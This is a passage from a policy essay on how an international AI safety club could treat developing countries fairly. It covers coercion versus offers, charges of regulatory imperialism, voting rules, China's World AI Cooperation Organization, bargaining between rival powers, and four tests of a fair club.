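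Open-weight models offer better protection, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country has downloaded. During the shutdown, the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. In India, the shutdown strengthened calls for open-source AI and for a domestic fund of $5 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026).

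Stafford and Trager's reasoning about payments also applies to sharing models and profits. A state that uses a model through an API learns little about how to build one, so it becomes more dependent while the leader moves further ahead. If the state has an open-weight model, it can at least keep using it if the leader breaks its promise. A club could require the governments of developer states to give notice before cutting off a member, except in an emergency, and help each member keep a tested open-weight model ready as a substitute. To share profits, it could put shares into an independent trust at the start, since those are harder to take back than a yearly donation.

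### Sharing without spreading the danger

The features that make open weights a reliable benefit also make them risky. Users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model if testers discover after release that it can help someone design a virus. Dennis and colleagues warn that the harm from misuse could outweigh the benefits of sharing, and that poor countries would have fewer resources to cope with it.

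Access through an API is easier to control. The developer can check who the customer is, watch for dangerous requests and close an account. These controls are imperfect, as the June order showed. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the example it saw minor, but accepted that probably no developer could make such safeguards perfect.

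A club can limit the danger of sharing models by choosing how members get access to each one. It could help members adapt and run open models that have already passed tests, since anyone can download them and withholding help would protect nobody. Members' security teams could use a model like Mythos through a monitored service, and only to scan systems they are responsible for. If even that were too risky, engineers from the club could run the scan and give the member the repairs.

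That last arrangement would suit a small state with few engineers, but the visiting team would learn the weaknesses in its payment system. A government might reasonably refuse to reveal these to engineers from a country that could exploit them. The club could let the state choose a team from a member it trusted and require the team to delete its records after the repairs.

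## When membership is an offer and when it is coercion

A government may let a club's engineers into its payment system because it welcomes their help or because it fears losing its AI models if it refuses, and outsiders can't tell which from its signature. A state joins if membership leaves it at least as well off as staying out (G + S − C ≥ −P), so it may sign only because the club has made staying out worse.

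For example, the imaginary small deployer state would join to keep its foreign models, even though membership with role-based duties would leave it $1 million a year worse off than before the club existed.

### How founders can remove the status quo

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that governments may join international institutions they would have preferred to prevent. Many scholars had assumed that governments join because every member expects to gain. Gruber pointed out that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they can set up an arrangement and profit from it without the others. Once they do, the others can no longer keep things as they were and can only choose between joining and staying out.

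One of Gruber's two main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement (the other is European monetary union). Mexico's government showed little interest in free trade with the United States for most of the 1980s. Then a trade agreement between the United States and Canada took effect in 1989, and Mexico risked losing American customers and investors to Canada. In 1990 Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, asked for a deal too. On Gruber's reading, Mexico did so because staying out had become worse than before. But Salinas also wanted a treaty that would make his market reforms hard to undo, so he would have seen the deal as a gain, and Mexico's decision to sign is consistent with both motives.

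Founders can cause this result without wanting it. Canada and the United States had their own reasons for trading more freely, and the founders of an AI safety club might think only about safety.

Pressure can also spread from one small state to the next. Suppose ten neighbours would each be $1 million a year worse off as members, and an outsider loses $0.4 million a year for every neighbour that joins and restricts trade with it. The founders could win over the first state with $1 million a year, the second with $0.6 million and the third with $0.2 million. Staying out would then cost each of the other seven $1.2 million a year, more than joining would, so they would join without being paid. The founders would have spent $1.8 million a year to bring in all ten, when leaving them no worse off than if none had joined would have cost $10 million. If the ten had negotiated together, they could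 have held out for the full amount.

### Threats, offers and the right baseline

Philosophers have long disputed what separates a threat from an offer. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes people worse off than they would have been in that course of events if they refuse, and an offer makes them better off if they accept. But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and promises to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen.

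Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses the moral baseline, so a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave people worse off than they have a right to be. David Zimmerman (1981) tried to define coercion without a theory of rights. In Zimmerman's example, a factory owner kidnaps someone, abandons them on an island, then offers them a badly paid job there. The victim is better off accepting, but the owner has coerced them by blocking their way back to something better. Another factory owner on the island who makes the same offer may be taking advantage of the victim but has not coerced them.

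Applying the moral baseline to an AI safety club means deciding whether a state has a right to buy American chips. Founders could say that nobody has to sell to anyone, while a poor state could say that it is entitled to ordinary trade unless it has done something dangerous. The pre-club baseline is easier to apply because it depends on what the state could buy before the club existed. By that baseline, members are making a threat if they stop selling the state those things until it joins, and an offer if joining would give it a model that no outsider could get before.

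The pre-club baseline should also include the new AI products a state could have expected to buy without the club. AI changes so quickly that a state which still had only its 2026 models in 2030 would have lost nothing compared with 2026, but it would be far behind where ordinary trade would have taken it.

The other adjustment is to leave out of the baseline any money that a state makes by endangering others. Suppose Cedar, the imaginary poor country with a large data centre, earns an extra $10 million a year because it never checks who rents the chips. A club that required checks would leave Cedar worse off than before, but Cedar has a weak claim to that income. Excluding it brings back some of the moral argument, and founders would be tempted to call any inconvenient income dangerous, so someone else should decide such cases.

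Dennis and colleagues describe a tactic much like a kidnapper's. A frontier developer state could put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease them in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. The US AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington never enforced, had some of this structure, since governments could negotiate relief from its new caps on chips. If a club formed in 2028 and used caps like these as its baseline, it could count the removal of a new restriction as a gift. The founders should set the baseline at a date before any such controls.

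Dennis and colleagues also warn that coercion can develop more slowly. A state accepts cheap access to a model on good terms, and its hospitals come to depend on it. Years later, the supplier's government threatens to withdraw access unless the state adopts some unrelated policy. Nobody could have detected this when the state joined, so a club would have to compare each member with the baseline regularly.

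Governments already worry about such dependence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among policy experts in July 2026. Participants said that many members of Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government restricted Fable 5. The US order made no demands of other countries, but it showed them how quickly such an order could take effect.

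### The charge of regulatory imperialism

Critics of European trade rules object that one group of states writes conditions that another has to meet. In 2023 Indonesia's chief economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, accused the EU of "regulatory imperialism" over its deforestation law. The law bans coffee, cocoa, palm oil and several other products from land cleared of forest since the end of 2020, even if the clearing was legal in the producing country. Exporters also have to supply the coordinates of each plot, so a small farmer who has cleared no forest could lose a European buyer because nobody has mapped the farm. In September 2023, seventeen countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia jointly protested against the law. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, has also complained that the EU's carbon charge is unilateral.

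The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU and to some whose systems produce results for use there. From December 2027, a firm in Nairobi that screens job applicants for a client in Berlin will have to meet requirements that Kenya's parliament had no part in writing. Rich countries object to this as well. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The United States can back such a complaint with tariffs, but Kenya has little leverage over the EU.

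An AI safety club could give critics an even stronger case, because poor countries have done little to create the danger. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Companies in these two countries earn much of the profit from frontier AI. If a club required Malawi to pay for a regulator or lose access to frontier models, Malawi would be paying to control a risk that others had created for their own benefit.

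The rules might also reflect other people's priorities. CSIS's *An Open Door* argues that the AI principles the G7 countries promote, such as transparency and explainability, rest on assumptions that fit the Global North. Organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. These rankings do not separate poor governments from rich ones, but they suggest that a club designed by safety researchers could misjudge what its members want most.

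Two coalitions of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) told the dialogue that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and that the South bears most of its burden, including badly paid work and the use of land and water. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent text for OpenAI's safety filters. A club could have detailed rules on models that help design viruses without having any on how companies treat the people who make models safer.

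But these campaigners want stricter control of companies and public investment in computing power, not light regulation. They also want "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle in climate treaties that every state must act but those that contributed more to the problem should do more. A club that put most of its duties on the states where frontier AI is developed would apply that principle.

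Safety rules can also preserve an existing advantage, whatever the intent. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose restrictions made the world safer but also created a lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The World Internet Conference report, led by Chinese and British researchers, criticises export controls as a zero-sum way to seek strategic advantage and calls for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance instead. China, as the main target of the controls, has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but many countries that buy chips would share that interest.

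### How far the replies go

The EU can answer that every state regulates what companies sell in its own market. Anu Bradford makes this case in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), a book on how European rules spread abroad. The EU applies the same rules to its own firms, and foreign firms that dislike them can sell elsewhere. Many follow the rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two.

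This is a good reason to test a Kenyan medical chatbot before a German clinic can buy it. It does not justify refusing to sell a model to a Kenyan clinic, since that would not protect any German patients. It also does not justify rejecting a careful firm's product because the firm's government has too few inspectors.

A club can justify those measures only by arguing that AI can do harm across borders. Someone could run a stolen model in Cedar's data centre and attack a bank in Brazil, so Brazil has a legitimate interest in whether Cedar checks its customers. A state that insisted on its right to ignore such dangers would also impose a risk on people who had no say in its laws. But this argument supports only duties that reduce the danger, so it can justify strict checks at a site with 40,000 chips but not requiring a testing laboratory in Fiji.

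Weak regulators also gain from the work of strong ones. Many small countries already rely on American or European decisions when they approve medicines. Similarly, if European testing makes a developer fix a model, a hospital in Malawi may get the improved version without Malawi spending anything. But the company may sell a different version in Africa, and European testers may miss errors in Chichewa, which many Malawians speak. The benefit also usually reaches Malawi whether or not it joins a club, so the club's founders cannot count it as a reward for joining.

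Some states copy foreign rules by choice. Brazil's data protection law of 2018 and Kenya's of 2019 both resemble the EU's. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting demanding AI duties although no club threatens to punish them for having none. Treating these governments as victims of the EU would be condescending, but they do face some pressure, because companies can move Europeans' personal data more easily to a country whose privacy law the EU has recognised. It would be clearer that a government had chosen freely if it adapted a foreign rule to local problems and kept enforcing it after the trade reward ended.

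The imperialism charge is therefore weak against product tests that members apply in their own markets, but much stronger against a club that cuts off supplies to deployer states, which pose little danger to anyone else.

### Votes on the rules

Poor states would have less reason to object if they helped write the rules. FATF is a bad model for this because most of the countries that follow its standards are not members.

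If votes in an AI safety club followed computing power, the United States could outvote every other country combined. If each state had one vote, more than a hundred developing countries could impose any duty they liked on the few states with frontier developers, and those states would probably leave. The ozone fund avoids both problems by requiring separate majorities of developing and developed countries. A club could likewise require separate majorities of developer or host states and of deployer states for any new duty.

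Requiring both founders and deployer states to approve rules could be slow when testers discover an urgent danger. The club could let its technical staff issue an emergency rule that expired after six months unless both groups approved it. Deployer states would have to follow a bad rule for half a year, but founders could not make it permanent without their approval.

A vote is also of little use to a government with nobody to study the proposals. Pacific island states could share a small team of experts, and the club's fund could pay for it. Without such a team, delegates from rich states and their companies would write the drafts, and the island states would see them too late to change much. Marie-Therese Png (2022), who studies the role of the Global South in AI governance, calls this kind of problem the "paradox of participation", in which organisers can include people in a discussion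 but exclude them from the decisions that matter.

The UN offers wider representation. All 193 member states could attend the Geneva dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all five UN regions, presented its first report at the dialogue. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. Several participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the dialogue was the first good opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape global AI governance.

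Other participants found the talks abstract. The United States took part at working level. The dialogue cannot approve a chip sale or stop a trade ban, and its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel has three years to work, but its chairs decided not to recommend policies because they feared doing so would politicise the evidence.

Even so, the panel could help a poor state inside a club. If founders proposed that every member test models for a particular danger, a government without testers could not judge whether this was necessary, but it could cite the panel's findings. The panel also plans a brief on how well different governance measures work, which might show which duties are worth paying for.

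Protest from outside sometimes changes rules too. The EU postponed its deforestation law twice, in 2024 and 2025, after exporting countries objected. But European companies had also lobbied for more time, and exporting countries still had no vote on the law.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Members of WAICO, China's organisation, take on few obligations. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Seven more states signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Togo, Sudan and Tanzania (Fudan University, 2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*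 (曹 and 孙, 2026).

At least 13 of WAICO's 38 members are African, although participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said it had few African members. They were right that it has no Western ones. Several of the African members, including Ethiopia and Togo, are LDCs and have far less influence in most bodies that write AI standards.

The terms are easy to accept. Membership does not restrict a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026). Members are supposed to treat each other as sovereign equals. The organisation's priorities are training and technical cooperation, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role.

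RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards as another function. If Chinese companies did most of the work on those standards and Tanzania built its hospital systems to meet them, Tanzania might later find it expensive to switch to the different standards of a Western-led club.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI agreements and institutions shortly before the signing. They scored how much each one emphasised seven groups of principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores into an index:

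orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the network of AI safety institutes −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. WAICO was also unusual in admitting any sovereign state regardless of its values. Of the other 14, only China's 2023 initiative combined open entry with such a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development.

The index is a useful summary but a poor guide to what a state should join. It subtracts safety from development, as if a country had to choose between them. It also has three positive terms and two negative ones, so an institution that fully supported all five principles would score +1 and appear to lean towards China's side. And the researchers scored WAICO on its stated aims but several other institutions on finished legal texts, which are usually more specific.

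WAICO imposes no trade penalty on countries that stay out, so its members probably expected to gain something by signing, if only China's goodwill. But joining requires so little that even a small expected gain would have been enough to persuade them. A country that owes China a lot of money might also have worried about the consequences of refusing.

So far WAICO itself offers members little. China became the first state to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, and the foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation up and running. In July President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That promise came from China rather than WAICO, and it amounts to 1,000 places a year, or about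 eight for each of 130 developing countries. The July conference also produced an action plan and a collection of examples of how more than 20 countries use AI.

Some experts in the discussion dismissed WAICO as being for show. That may be premature after five months, since the ozone treaty's fund took more than three years to start working. These experts also suggested that China had helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models than through diplomatic promises. A clinic in Lilongwe can download such a model whether or not Malawi joins WAICO, so the models give Malawi no particular reason to join.

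### Bargaining between rivals

The Center for Data Innovation's *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI* (2025) says developing countries are "keenly aware of their leverage" as the United States and China compete for them. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the rivalry turns access to chips and algorithms into a means of coercion.

Membership can be an offer or coercion, depending on how much a state would lose outside the club. Suppose China offers the small deployer state help worth $2 million a year if it stays out.

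| What the club does to outsiders | Annual result of staying out, with China's offer | Annual result of joining without support | Support the club must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans their AI products, a loss of $0.5 million | +$1.5 million | −$1 million | $2.5 million |
| Also cuts off their models, a loss of $6 million | −$4 million | −$1 million | None |

In the first case, China's offer makes the state $2 million a year better off whichever side it chooses, because the club would have to pay $2.5 million instead of $0.5 million. In the second, the state joins without payment despite the offer. China's help would improve the state's bargaining position there only if it included models good enough to replace most of those the state stood to lose.

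For now, states can often accept both sides' offers. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed WAICO's agreement in July. Brazil and Indonesia have large markets that both powers want. Dhanani points to India and the Gulf states as other suppliers. But a club that banned exports to uncertified states might force countries to choose, and Togo would have much less to bargain with than Brazil.

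American promises are not much firmer than Chinese ones. Pax Silica expects to fund three projects at $1 million to $50 million each, beginning with a pilot at Panama's ports. Several participants in the July discussion questioned what else it had to offer.

Competition between donors can also weaken the conditions they attach to aid. Thad Dunning (2004) found that aid was associated with more democracy in Africa only from the late 1980s, as the Cold War ended. Before that, Western donors could not credibly threaten to abandon an ally that might turn to Moscow. Diego Hernandez (2017) found that World Bank loans to African countries came with fewer conditions when the countries also received Chinese aid.

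Having fewer conditions can sometimes be good. Many people thought the World Bank's conditions were harmful, and a rival donor can help a poor state resist a pointless requirement, such as a laboratory it does not need. But aid conditions mostly affect the country that receives the money. If Cedar used a Chinese offer to avoid checking who rented its 40,000 chips, people in other countries could suffer.

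A club should therefore compete by offering money and access, without changing the few duties that protect outsiders. This would work much better if China required the same customer checks. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents that involve open-weight models. Customer checks at large data centres might be another, because neither government wants criminals to run a stolen model.

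### Four tests for a club

These arguments suggest four tests of whether a club's terms are fair to a developing country. Two hypothetical clubs show how the tests work.

| | Strict club | Lenient club |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of outsiders | No chips, models or AI imports | Ordinary trade, but no early access to new models |
| Duties | A licensing law and a testing laboratory in every state | An incident contact in every state |
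| Proof required | Certification of the whole state | A written promise |
| Help with costs | None | None |
| Who votes on the rules | The founders | All members |

**Does membership leave the state at least as well off as it was before the club existed?** The strict club's full duties would leave the small deployer state $3 million a year worse off. The club's safety benefits could offset some of that loss. If an AI disaster would cost the state $100 million and the club cut the yearly chance from 2% to 1%, the added safety would be worth $1 million a year, leaving the state $2 million worse off. The strict club therefore fails this test unless it adds support or drops unnecessary duties.

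In the lenient club, an incident contact might cost the state $0.2 million a year. Early access to new models would be worth $0.5 million if the state's few engineers could fix only some of the flaws they found. The state would gain $0.3 million, so this club passes, though it may do nothing to make a disaster less likely.

One way to check whether a duty matches the risk is to ask what harm would follow if the state did not carry it out, and whether another state could prevent that harm more cheaply. Requiring the small deployer state to run a laboratory fails this check because the laboratory would repeat tests that developer states had already done. The same club's rules may be right for Alder, the imaginary country that plans to train a frontier model.

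The lenient club has the opposite fault. Alder could train its model after making a written promise, and Cedar could run its huge data centre with only an incident contact. The small state's duties would be suitably light, but it would be exposed to whatever went wrong in Alder. A developing country can therefore have good reason to want a stricter club, as long as the stricter rules apply to other states that create more danger.

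**Can a willing government afford to comply?** In the strict club, even a willing government cannot keep its models if it has no money for a laboratory. The founders could change this without weakening any duty on developers by paying for inspectors and treating the state as certified while it followed an agreed schedule. They would also have to accept the state's certificate once it had earned one.

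Membership in the lenient club is an offer at first, because almost any government can name a contact. But if the club later demanded full certification, members whose hospitals already depended on its models might be unable to comply or to leave. The club should promise that any new duty for deployer states will come with the time and money to meet it.

**Do the states that must follow the rules have a say in them?** The strict club fails this test because a new member would have to carry out rules that only the founders could change. Giving deployer states a separate majority vote would fix this, as long as they had staff to prepare for the meetings.

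The lenient club gives everyone a vote, but members have little to decide if the rules don't bind anyone. A company in San Francisco or an official in Washington might still make the important choices, such as who gets a new model first. The club's record after a few years would be the best evidence of deployer states' influence. If they had never blocked or changed a duty, their votes would probably be a formality.
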